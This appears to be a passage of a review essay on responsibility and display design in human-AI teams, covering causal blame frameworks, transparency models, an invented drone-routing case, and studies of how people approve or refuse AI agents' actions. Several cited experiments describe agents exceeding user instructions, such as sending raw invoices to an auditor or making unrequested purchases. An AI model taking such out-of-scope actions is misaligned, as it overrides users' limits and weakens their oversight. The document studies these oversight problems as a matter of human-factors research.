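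Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also take into account what each party should have known. They represent the decision as a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. Changing one equation and recalculating the rest shows what would have happened under a different policy. The blameworthiness of a policy is how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative:

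δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)}

They allow for a discount if the policy also saves money or time.

To decide who is responsible for a particular error, they consider a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. An error is avoidable if the person would have got the case right alone, and inevitable if she would have made the same error. The person is responsible only for inevitable errors in cases the AI referred to her. The AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism are responsible for all other errors.

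Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, with a stronger neural network standing in for the doctor. The combined system made 158 errors. Of these, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable cases the AI had not referred to the doctor, and 2 were inevitable cases it had referred. The simulated doctor was therefore responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors, although a hospital might well describe such a system as having a doctor in the loop.

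The framework departs from a purely causal test in how it treats the 83 unreferred errors. Referring those cases would have changed nothing, so on causal grounds the designers could say their mechanism did no harm. Qi and colleagues still hold them responsible, because a responsible AI system should always allow for the possibility that a person could help. That seems fair to the designers, who didn't know in advance which cases a person couldn't help with. But if Porter and colleagues are right that a machine can have a task but no duty, the AI's share of the responsibility has to go to the people who built or deployed it.

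The framework deals less well with a doctor who would have been right alone but was misled by the AI's suggestion on a case it referred to her. The framework defines this error as avoidable, so it attributes the error to the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism, even though the referral worked. That may be right if the system had tailored its explanation to persuade her, but it seems too generous to her if she barely looked at the image. The X-ray test couldn't produce this case because the network standing in for the doctor classified images without any AI advice.

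In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) try to isolate the machine's influence on the person. In their example, an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The AI suggests treatment C and the patient does badly. If we rerun the case with treatment E to see whether it would have been better, an improved result could mean that E is the better treatment, or that suggesting E would have prompted the clinician to do something different.

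To separate these, they first work out what the clinician would have done, at that point and afterwards, if the AI had suggested E. They then rerun the case, keeping the AI's actual suggestions but replacing the clinician's actions with these hypothetical ones. Any change in the outcome must have come through the clinician. The method also works for a series of decisions in which each party responds to the other.

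This comes closest to measuring the steering in the opening example, but it requires knowing how a person would have responded to suggestions she never received. Data alone generally can't show this, so Triantafyllou and colleagues add a technical assumption. Their experiments are also simulations. A machine that models its operator contains an estimate of how she would respond, but investigators might hesitate to rely on evidence from the system they are investigating.

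### When the machine or the person changes

The ResQu score assumes a stable system. Suppose the controller follows the machine 99% of the time in January and 80% of the time in February, after an update, with the same number of decisions each month. Her scores are 0.08 and 0.72. If an analyst pools the two months, the follow rate is 89.5% and the score is 0.48. This score describes neither month and is higher than the average of the two monthly scores, which is 0.40.

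Douer and Meyer acknowledge this limit and recommend calculating the score repeatedly to check whether it settles, or using only stable periods. They treated the first 50 trials with each aid in their experiments as practice. But a system that keeps adapting may never settle, and short periods contain few overrides. At a follow rate of 99%, 100 decisions contain one override on average. The score would be 0 with no overrides, 0.08 with one and 0.14 with two, so an apparent change from one week to the next could easily be chance.

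If the system switches between a few fixed modes, the log can record the mode and the analyst can calculate a separate score for each, for instance with the alert filter on and with it off. This might show that the controller contributes a good deal in quiet traffic and almost nothing in heavy traffic, which a single average would hide. Separate scores don't help if the filter's own rules are changing.

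Saad and Meyer's *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* extends the approach to decisions whose relevant quantities change over time. This should suit a case like the drifting aircraft, where each radar sweep strengthens the evidence. If the machine has also learned a new rule since last month, investigators will want to know what caused the change.

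*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates how a model trained in stages would have behaved if the updates from one stage had never happened, and attributes the difference to that stage. If a conflict detector started grading a dangerous kind of drift as routine, its developers could use this method to check whether the latest retraining was the cause. The method doesn't directly suit a detector that learns continuously during use, because its training has no separate stages.

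## What must a person be shown to take responsibility for an action?

A controller has to decide in seconds, using what is on her screen, though investigators may later spend weeks working out how much she contributed to the decision and which update changed her software. If she is to answer for the decision, someone has to settle beforehand what the screen must show. Gillespie's phrase "the essential information" is too vague for a designer to know what to display. The control and knowledge conditions are more specific.

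### Would she have a fair excuse?

Together, the two conditions cover the action, what makes it wrong or dangerous, its likely consequences, the alternatives and the operator's power to affect the outcome. In practice, she also has to know how to intervene and how much time she has to do it.

These headings cover a huge number of possible facts, so a designer needs a way to choose among them. One way is to treat a fact as essential if lacking it would give the operator a fair excuse when something went wrong. She has a fair excuse if the fact could have changed a competent operator's decision, she couldn't have found it elsewhere in time, and she wasn't to blame for lacking it. The state of a drone's battery is usually essential, but the serial number of its motor isn't, because no sensible decision in flight depends on that number.

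Under this test, if designers leave out an essential fact because the screen is full, the operator still has an excuse and the designers must answer for the omission. So when designers choose what to display, they also help decide who will answer for what.

A person can learn some of the essential facts in training. Philosophers disagree about whether she must be thinking of a fact when she acts or only know it in the background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. The babysitter still seems to be at fault, which favours the looser requirement. If background knowledge is enough, training can cover facts that stay the same, such as how to stop a drone, but not facts that change during a shift, such as which notices are being withheld from the display. Adaptation makes more facts changeable,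 so more of them have to be shown on the screen instead of in the manual.

They also have to be noticeable once they are there, unlike the change to HOLD that all three Asiana pilots missed.

### What existing frameworks include

The best-known model of what a machine should reveal comes from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. It has three levels:

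- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the prediction is.

Level 1 corresponds closely to awareness of the action, and Level 3 to awareness of its consequences. Level 2 helps the operator judge whether the proposal has a sound basis. Chen and colleagues don't expect more transparency to always increase trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

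They also think an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests a slightly longer list for combat: the recommendation, the reason, the confidence and the next action. The longer list seems better for accountability, at least if the reason is short and easy to check. An operator who reads "detour to avoid storm" can glance at the weather radar, but without the reason she may not know where to look.

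Another common framework uses the terms observability, predictability and directability, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues made central to their design method, "coactive design". The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), published by the US non-profit MITRE, turns these and seven other themes into requirements that engineers can adapt. Observability means that a person can see what the machine is doing and what its recommendations are based on. Predictability means that the person can also tell what it will do next. Directability means that the person can easily redirect it, stop it or take over.

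Directability is the main addition to the three levels, because someone could understand a machine perfectly and still be unable to change what it does. McDermott and colleagues argue that people must be able to direct the system because they are ultimately accountable for its performance. Their guide also requires the machine to point out information it did not consider, give the time of its last data update, and make its changes observable as it adapts.

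In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie adds that the interface must clearly state any problem the system can't resolve, with the relevant information and the options the system considered. Each part of the system predicts the consequences of its options before acting, and the leader should be able to see those predictions.

Listing the planner's options matters because, as Gillespie observes, AI will always generate a solution. If the screen shows only the chosen route, the operator can't tell whether it is excellent or the least bad of three poor ones. McDermott and colleagues sensibly require that the options be operationally distinct, since three versions of the same detour give the operator very little choice.

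These lists can be compared with the requirements engineers specify. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and papers into six categories with 21 subcategories. In a check on another 448 requirements, 412 fit the scheme.

Much of the overlap is reassuring. Of the original 361 requirements, 35 concern the visibility of the system's status, 23 concern its reasons and the consequences of its proposals, 13 concern who is responsible for which task, and 10 concern changes of mode. Only three concern telling the operator that a problem is beyond a decision aid's abilities. The counts reflect what the sources covered, so they are a poor guide to importance, but three seems very few given how important it is for the operator to know when the machine can't handle a problem.

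The taxonomy by Mavridou and colleagues has gaps that matter most in a team whose machine adapts. None of its 21 subcategories is specifically about what a display has hidden or what the system has inferred about its operator. "Human status visibility" mostly concerns information the person gives the robot, such as her priorities. Mavridou and colleagues, who also interviewed five specialists, acknowledge that the taxonomy doesn't fully cover the need to anticipate when authority will pass from one party to the other.

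### A drone, a storm and a campsite

In an invented case, a supervisor oversees six drones that carry blood samples from rural clinics to a hospital. A storm approaches the route of Drone 3, and the planner proposes a detour. Her screen shows a dashed line on a map and the prompt "Approve new route for Drone 3?" She presses yes. The drone runs out of charge and comes down on a campsite, injuring someone.

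The old route was 18 km long and the detour is 24 km. In still air, the battery would last for another 30 km, but the planner estimates that a headwind will reduce this by 5% to 25%:

30 × 0.95 = 28.5 km, which leaves 4.5 km to spare

30 × 0.75 = 22.5 km, which is 1.5 km short

A display that gave only the midpoint estimate, 25.5 km, would show the drone arriving with 1.5 km to spare, and the supervisor would not know that it might fail to arrive.

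Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, because people misjudge probabilities near 0 and 1. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, though it cuts failures from five in 100 to one. They describe a proposed fuel display that suits this case well. It is a grid of blocks with a red line at the refuelling limit, and the blocks a new plan would use turn red if they fall below the line.

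They also advise stating military outcomes as chances of success, since people tend to take bigger risks when thinking about losses. That advice seems wrong for the supervisor, because saying a drone is "likely to arrive" leaves out what it could fall on along the route if it doesn't.

Showing uncertainty also removes an excuse. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, because uncertainty about harm is a reason to hold back. So once the supervisor sees that the drone may run short, she has a duty to hesitate. That duty is fair only if she has a safer option and time to take it. A supplier could abuse the principle by marking every route "uncertain", which would shift blame to her without helping her tell risky routes from safe ones.

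The system in this case was also adapting to the supervisor. It had detected that she was slow to reply, inferred that she was busy, and postponed two notices that it classed as routine. One reported that the campsite, which the map listed as closed for the season, had opened that morning. She knew that the system sometimes postponed notices, but had no sign that it had done so this time. A line such as "2 notices postponed: 1 ground, 1 maintenance" would have shown her which kinds of notice to check. The categories are important because a count alone would be little more useful than a sentence in the manual saying that the system sometimes postpones notices.

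The software had also changed. The planner used to avoid all campsites, but after an update the previous night it would cross those listed as closed. She needed to know about the one change that affected this route, and release notes with 40 entries would not have helped her much. The developer could find that change by running the old version on the same request and comparing the results, as Bansal and colleagues do with versions of a classifier.

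The supervisor also needed to be shown who had authority over the detour. In FLEX-IT, a prototype interface that Chen and colleagues describe, a proposed route appears as a dashed line that becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan. The supervisor had learned this convention and assumed that the drone would wait for her. But the system had classified her as busy and switched to management by exception, so the dashed line now meant that the drone would take the detour after 60 seconds even if she did nothing. The fighter-aviation framework recommends making advisory, consent-based and emergency modes visibly distinct, which would have prevented this misunderstanding.

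An operator may also need to see when the system has estimated that she is busy. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a Dutch report on human teams with drone swarms, Longo (2026) describes an "asymmetric transparency" in which the machine measures the operator ever more closely while she can't inspect its reasoning. Longo also warns that estimators trained on neurotypical people may misread others and so reduce someone's role for no good reason.

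These are strong reasons to let her see and correct the estimate. But by the excuse test, the estimate matters less than its effects. If she knows which notices are missing and who will act, not knowing her workload score gives her little excuse for approving a bad route. So it seems enough to let her open the score with one press. If the score has reduced her authority, though, the screen should show the reason for the change, because she may need to dispute it at once.

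Finally, she needs evidence that doesn't come from the planner. If the planner is wrong about the wind, its range estimate, arrival time and stated confidence may all be wrong too. A live weather radar or a wind reading from another drone could reveal the mistake.

### The core and the adaptable part

An adaptive display can keep all this manageable if designers divide it in two. The system may never remove or delay the core, but it may change the rest to suit the operator. For the supervisor, the core might look like this:

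| Core item | What she would see | Her excuse without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and main reason | Drone 3: 24 km detour around storm | "I didn't know what I was approving, or why." |
| Authority, deadline and a way to stop | Starts in 60 seconds unless you press Stop | "I thought it would wait for me." |
| Consequences and their range | From 4.5 km to spare to 1.5 km short; crosses campsite (listed as closed) | "It looked safe." |
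| Unresolved problems | Latest wind reading is 25 minutes old | "I thought the planner had checked." |
| Other options | Land at farm strip; samples arrive 2 hours late | "I thought this was the only way." |
| What is hidden or delayed | 2 notices postponed: 1 ground, 1 maintenance | "I thought I was seeing everything." |
| Relevant changes | Previous version would have avoided the campsite | "It never used to do that." |
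| Independent evidence | Live weather radar | "I had no way to check." |

The types of information are fixed, while the values change with the situation. Each field should stay in place even when it has little to show, so that the supervisor sees "0 notices postponed" when nothing is missing. If the field disappeared, the supervisor couldn't tell whether the list was empty or hidden.

Jalaeian and colleagues' design heuristics offer some support for this. They recommend permanent displays for complex and uncertain situations, and displays that appear only under certain conditions for simpler ones. A pop-up warning depends on the rule that triggers it, and in an adaptive system that rule may be what has gone wrong.

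The timing of adaptation is another reason for a fixed core. Mavridou and colleagues' collection includes a requirement from a US Federal Aviation Administration standard that adaptive automation should start when the user is already ignoring a critical amount of information. By then she is unlikely to notice that her display has changed.

The system can safely adapt quite a lot of the remaining display:

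- **Layout and format.** It can enlarge the map or replace text with symbols, because the information stays the same and she may read one format faster.
- **Drones that need no decision.** It can reduce the other five to a single line saying that they are on course, provided that a problem with any of them restores the details.
- **Detailed reasoning.** It can keep the full calculation behind a button, because she couldn't use it in 60 seconds but may want it when she has more time.
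- **Routine notices.** It can postpone them as long as the core shows how many there are and what they concern, because she can then decide whether to open them.

The system may also adapt the wording of the main reason, but it should not replace that reason with a more persuasive one, as Li and Yin's system did.

The same division would have helped the air traffic controller. Her job is to keep aircraft apart, so she must answer for what happens when one of hers leaves its altitude. An alert about that belongs in the core, whatever priority the software gives it. Information about aircraft that will never enter her sector belongs in the adaptable part.

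Eight items are still a lot to read in a minute while five other drones are flying. Experiments would have to show how much people can absorb, but some of the load comes from too many requests for approval. Gillespie accepts that a leader can't question every decision before the system acts, and proposes that only defined types of critical action should trigger an enquiry. The drones could make short detours over empty fields without requesting approval, within limits set in advance, and request it only for routes that pass over people or approach the battery limit.

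If an urgent decision leaves too little time to read the core, asking for approval achieves very little. It would be more honest for the drone to take a safe action that people agreed on beforehand, such as landing at the farm strip. The people who chose that action had time to think about it, and they would answer for it.

### How much awareness does responsibility require?

Longo disagrees with the assumption behind all this, that an operator needs to be aware of a good deal before she can be responsible for a particular action. In Longo's view, the usual ethical frameworks equate responsibility with control and assume a person can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness of the situation. Hardly anyone works that way, and a person supervising a swarm is especially unlikely to.

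Longo's alternative draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie's "traffic-participation view" of moral agency. On this view, people are responsible if they can generally recognise the relevant reasons, respond to them as their role requires, and answer for what they do through praise, blame and correction over time. An experienced driver, for example, may brake without consciously deciding to, but we still hold them responsible. Longo wants systems to sustain this capacity to respond, which the report calls "response-ability".

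Longo would keep several parts of the core. The interface should show uncertainty and evidence against the machine's conclusion, and state the operator's current role. The operator should also understand when and why the level of autonomy changes, and be able to contest the change. This emphasizes the system's estimate of the operator more than the excuse test does.

Other items would probably come off the screen. If the supervisor doesn't need to foresee the result of each flight, she doesn't need a forecast and a list of alternatives for every detour, or a comparison of each route with the one the previous version would have chosen. Training, operating limits and later reviews would serve the purpose of those items. Reviewers would use records of the reasons available at the time, and would distinguish an overloaded operator from one who broke a rule and from one who reasonably disagreed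 with it.

A dashboard can satisfy a formal requirement by displaying confidence scores and reasons, yet give the operator no real ability to check or correct the machine. Longo calls this a "transparency fallacy". In the drone case, all eight items listed above would be useless if the operator's Stop button didn't work or if her employer penalised her for every late sample.

Longo's argument resembles a philosophical dispute about ignorance. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen hold that people are to blame for a wrong they did in ignorance only if their ignorance resulted from an earlier wrong they did knowingly. On their view, a supervisor who honestly overlooked a line on her screen would almost never be to blame, however good the display was. Most philosophers think this view excuses far too many people.

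By contrast, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* raises the possibility that merely being capable of awareness is enough for responsibility. This would make it easier to hold operators responsible, but a careless designer could also argue that the campsite notice was available because the supervisor could have found it three menus down.

William FitzPatrick's account of culpable ignorance suggests a reasonable limit. He blames a person for her ignorance if she could reasonably have been expected to inform herself, given her abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so through a vice such as laziness or overconfidence. A display creates or removes such opportunities. The supervisor could reasonably be expected to open a notice that the core listed, but not to search the menus for one she had no reason to suspect existed.

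Longo is right that an operator can be responsible without seeing everything. But the argument relies on operators learning over time, which makes it weaker, at least for adaptive systems. A driver learns from corrections partly because the brakes work the same way the next day. If an update changes how the planner treats campsites, the supervisor's past experience can mislead her, and a review after the accident comes too late for the person who was hurt. So even if she is shown much less, news of a relevant change seems to be one of the last things to remove.

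What a supervisor must be shown also depends on the size of the team. With six drones and occasional requests, she can reasonably answer for a single route if she has the core in front of her. Longo's approach fits better with 200 drones, when she can no longer do this. People would keep control of the mission's purpose, its limits and the cases the system refers to them. To answer for a rule she sets, such as "cross no campsites, open or closed", a supervisor needs to know how much delay it will cause and whether the planner is obeying it, but she doesn't need to have seen Drone 3's route.

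## How do designers find out how much information is enough?

Designers can find out whether the eight items in the drone supervisor's core are too many by analysing the operator's decisions, listing the information each decision needs, building a prototype, and then testing it in a simulation where the machine sometimes makes mistakes. They can't tell from the eight items alone, and the earlier steps miss things that only the later ones can reveal.

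### From interviews to a prototype

Designers start with cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for finding out which decisions people make in a job and what they base them on. The guide by McDermott and colleagues sets out a 90-minute interview. The first third covers the job and the planned machine, and the rest covers topics such as how the expert notices problems and improvises. The guide recommends interviewing at least three to five experts per role, so a team with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. Experts often describe their work vaguely, so interviewers should ask about particular occasions.

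Interviews with experts produce a list of critical decisions, each with its goals, cues and difficulties. One entry for a drone supervisor might be "approve a detour", with battery charge and weather among the cues. But experts can't describe the mistakes of a machine that nobody has used yet, and they may not think to mention conditions they take for granted. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that became clear only there. The report therefore recommends field observation as well as interviews.

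Next, designers turn the interview notes into written requirements for the information the system must provide. They should also record which facts are stable enough to leave to training. The list of requirements can grow too long, because every expert can add an item and nobody has much reason to remove one. The National Academies also point out that most work on requirements assumes software that performs the same way every time. A list that suits one version of a learning system may omit a fact that matters in the next.

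Testing a prototype quickly shows designers which information people find useless. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two prototypes that Spanish air traffic staff tried in three-day simulations. One detected conflicts between aircraft and suggested solutions in a table whose columns the controllers could hide. Controllers said they mainly needed to know which flights were involved, how long they had, how close the aircraft would pass, the best solution, and when the flight should return to its planned route. A graphic of the conflicting paths added nothing useful to what was on the radar screen. The controllers preferred to see one solution by default and look up others when they wanted to.

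The other prototype planned traffic flows a day ahead and could show each step its algorithm took to reach a solution. Staff said they would not consult this during operations, but that it would probably be useful in training and certification. Information that is too much for the working display may therefore still be worth providing for other uses.

These are opinions about what is useful, though, and people base them on the cases they have seen. None of the five items controllers mainly wanted would show that the display was leaving something out or that its data were old. If a machine is usually right, people will probably ask for information that helps them carry out its advice and not notice that they lack the information they would need to reject it.

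### Planting errors

In the last step, experimenters deliberately make the simulated machine fail and count how often operators notice. Valle and colleagues did this with the conflict prototype while it was acting on its own, and the controllers detected the malfunction and took over every time. The researchers say they expected this because the controllers were well trained. A malfunction may also be easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

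In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested plausible wrong answers with 36 people who wrote Python programs with the help of a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made it fail an automatic check in two, and had a "silent" defect that passed the check in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

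Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Designers therefore can't replace this kind of test by asking operators how sure they feel.

The timing of a planted error also seems to matter. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but people seem to stop being alert soon after a failure. A test that plants errors close together may therefore make a display look safer than it is.

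In the study, heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the people who caught a defect from those who missed it, and eye movements did not do so reliably. The people who caught defects spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8) and spent more of that time without typing. An adaptive system whose operator model treats a pause as idleness might therefore give someone more to do just when she is checking the machine's work.

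Even in a good simulation, operators know they are in a test, and designers can plant only the errors they have thought of. The National Academies recommend testing teams at and beyond the limits of what the AI can handle, which at least includes conditions its developers did not design it for.

### What happens when people see more

Several experiments have compared displays with more and less information in a simulated task where people choose which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a program recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. At low transparency, people saw how much weight the program gave each capability, such as fuel consumption. At high transparency, they also saw how it made its calculations, and they were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Showing some participants the program's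 estimate of how likely each recommendation was to be right made no overall difference.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested extra information with and without a recommendation. The information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, though they had expected it to help most without one. This gives some support to showing the main reason next to the proposed action.

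The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes experiments in which transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. But Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. "Transparency" covers very different displays, so an average is little help in deciding whether to include a particular piece of information.

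*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison for current AI agents, which use language models to run commands, edit files and send messages. Eighty volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looked harmless but contained the raw invoices.

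Each volunteer used one of four displays. The simplest showed a short description of the action, and the second showed its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, but connected the relevant steps and described their combined effect in a sentence or two.

| | Short description | Exact details | Instruction and log | Consequence stated |
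|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Safe actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16 s | 23 s | 39 s | 33 s |
| Workload score | 27 | 32 | 44 | 43 |

Workload rose with the amount of information here, but in both vehicle experiments people with more information reported less workload. This is probably because people in the vehicle task had to compare the vehicles anyway, and the display did part of the comparison for them. Someone who sees only a short description of an agent's action has little to do except press a button. Designers should therefore be careful about treating low workload as a success, since it may mean that nobody is checking the agent's actions.

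Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the simplest display to the fullest, mostly because of the added facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the last display than with the one before it, but the interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so it includes no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 unsafe actions with either of these two displays.

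More information can also make errors harder to find. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted apartment prices using a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an AI agent had answered questions correctly. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, and 77% with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. That is not a meaningful improvement in so small a study, though people who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the redesigned display.

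People's reliance on the agent got worse in one respect, as they were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer. Their confidence in these cases averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the redesigned display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green check marks beside requirements may have contributed. The display showed a check mark whenever the agent concluded that a requirement had been met, even if it hadn't.

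A useful measure of reliance is the approval rate for safe actions minus the approval rate for unsafe ones. Among Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, this gap grew from 37 percentage points with the simplest display to 62 with the fullest, which shows that they had become better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, not just more suspicious.

### Is one more item worth it?

Reading an item takes attention from something else. A value-of-information calculation compares that cost with what the item saves. Suppose that a machine's advice is wrong 10% of the time, that acting on wrong advice costs 100, and that a new item on the display would let the operator catch half the errors. The costs could be in minutes of delay or in dollars. On average, the item saves this much per decision:

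0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5

If reading the item costs 2 in attention, showing it gains 3. If reading it costs 6, showing it loses 1.

An operator's attention is more valuable when they are busy, so the same item may be worth showing at ten o'clock but not at eleven. This is probably the best argument for letting a display adapt. But heavy traffic may change the other numbers too. If it also raises the machine's error rate to 15%, the item is worth 7.5 and should stay on the screen even if the attention it takes is worth 6.

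Items also overlap in the errors they catch. If a second item catches half of the errors that the first one missed, it is worth 2.5, and a third item of the same kind is worth 1.25. If each item takes attention worth 2, the designer should stop after two. An item that catches only the errors the first one already catches is worth nothing, however useful it looks by itself.

The figures from Hossain and colleagues show that the benefit of a fuller display depends heavily on how common unsafe requests are. If 10 out of 100 requests are unsafe, the fullest display would stop about three more unsafe actions than the short description. It would also lead to about five more needless refusals and, based on median times, 28 more minutes of reading. If only 1 request in 100 is unsafe, the added refusals and reading time are nearly the same, but people would have to review more than 300 requests to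 stop one more unsafe action.

An item can fail this test and still be necessary for accountability. Suppose the line that tells the drone supervisor about postponed notices would help her catch only 1% of errors. By the same arithmetic, its value is 0.1, which is too low to justify almost any demand on her attention. But without that line she can't know that a notice is missing, so she has a fair excuse when a missing notice matters. The calculation includes only the decisions that an item improves, not whether she can fairly be held accountable for the others.

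The calculation also adds together effects on different people, since her employer benefits from the attention she saves while someone at a campsite suffers from the error. It relies on the designer's estimate of how often the machine is wrong, which may be out of date.

A display should not make decisions worse overall just so that the operator can take the blame. If showing an item harms decisions more than it helps them, the designer should first try to make it easier to read, for instance by replacing a sentence with a number that always appears in the same place. If that fails, the designer can leave the item out, but is then accountable for the omission.

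### Hundreds of small requests

A single permission request may take little attention, but an AI agent can make dozens or hundreds in a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, we would expect this decline if people tire of approving requests.

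Working developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. Developers of safety-critical systems skipped close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action surveyed.

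Uninformative approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases people had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

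These habits can also mislead a system that learns from its operator. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. An agent that treated each approval as a preference would learn to ask less often about actions that nobody had really considered.

Test results also affect how an inquiry should judge a bad approval. If about 95 of 100 testers approve a dangerous command after 50 earlier requests, a developer who does the same has done what the design makes almost everyone do. Her approval is in the log, but the people who decided to ask her so often should do most of the explaining.

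### Do fewer requests help?

The obvious remedy is to ask users less often. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

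One group had to approve every action. For another, a language model allowed eight actions and left the group to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The last group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| | Requests per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 18 | 60% |
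| Model chooses what to refer | 10 | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

Fewer requests did not make people more careful with the ones that remained. People who were asked to approve every action allowed 40% of the excessive actions they saw. The figure was 46% when the model chose the requests, and 67% when the requests came from people's own rules. People set 114 of those 140 rules to "ask", so most of the rules left the decision for later. Yan assigned some people to the own-rules group without randomisation, so comparisons with that group are less reliable. The session took about 11 minutes, which gave people little time to tire, so fewer requests might help more over a full working day.

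Anthropic's remedy relies less on people. An automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In this experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the check alone, and missed 110.

Agents can also work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84%, but notes that it works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

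People may still be useful for larger questions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some may have preferred a different plan, so this doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one, but they do seem to read plans. It makes sense to ask people about the purpose and limits of the work, and to leave most individual commands to an automated check. The people who choose and test that check then have to answer for what it lets through.

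### Setting a pass mark

The National Academies distinguish a measure, such as the time an operator takes to recover from a failure, from the threshold that counts as good enough. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so there is no standard figure for designers to copy. For the drone supervisor's display, they might start with these:

| Measure | Possible pass mark | Problem it would reveal |
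|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught while the display is adapting | At least 90%, and at most 5 points below a fixed display | The adaptation hides evidence |
| Sound proposals accepted | At least 90% | Operators refuse nearly everything |
| Planted errors caught in the last hour of a shift | At most 5 points below the first hour | Repeated requests wear people down |
| Operators who can say, when the simulation pauses, what the display is withholding and who will act next | At least 95% | Nobody reads the core |
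| Decisions made with 15 seconds or more to spare | At least 95% | The deadline is too short |

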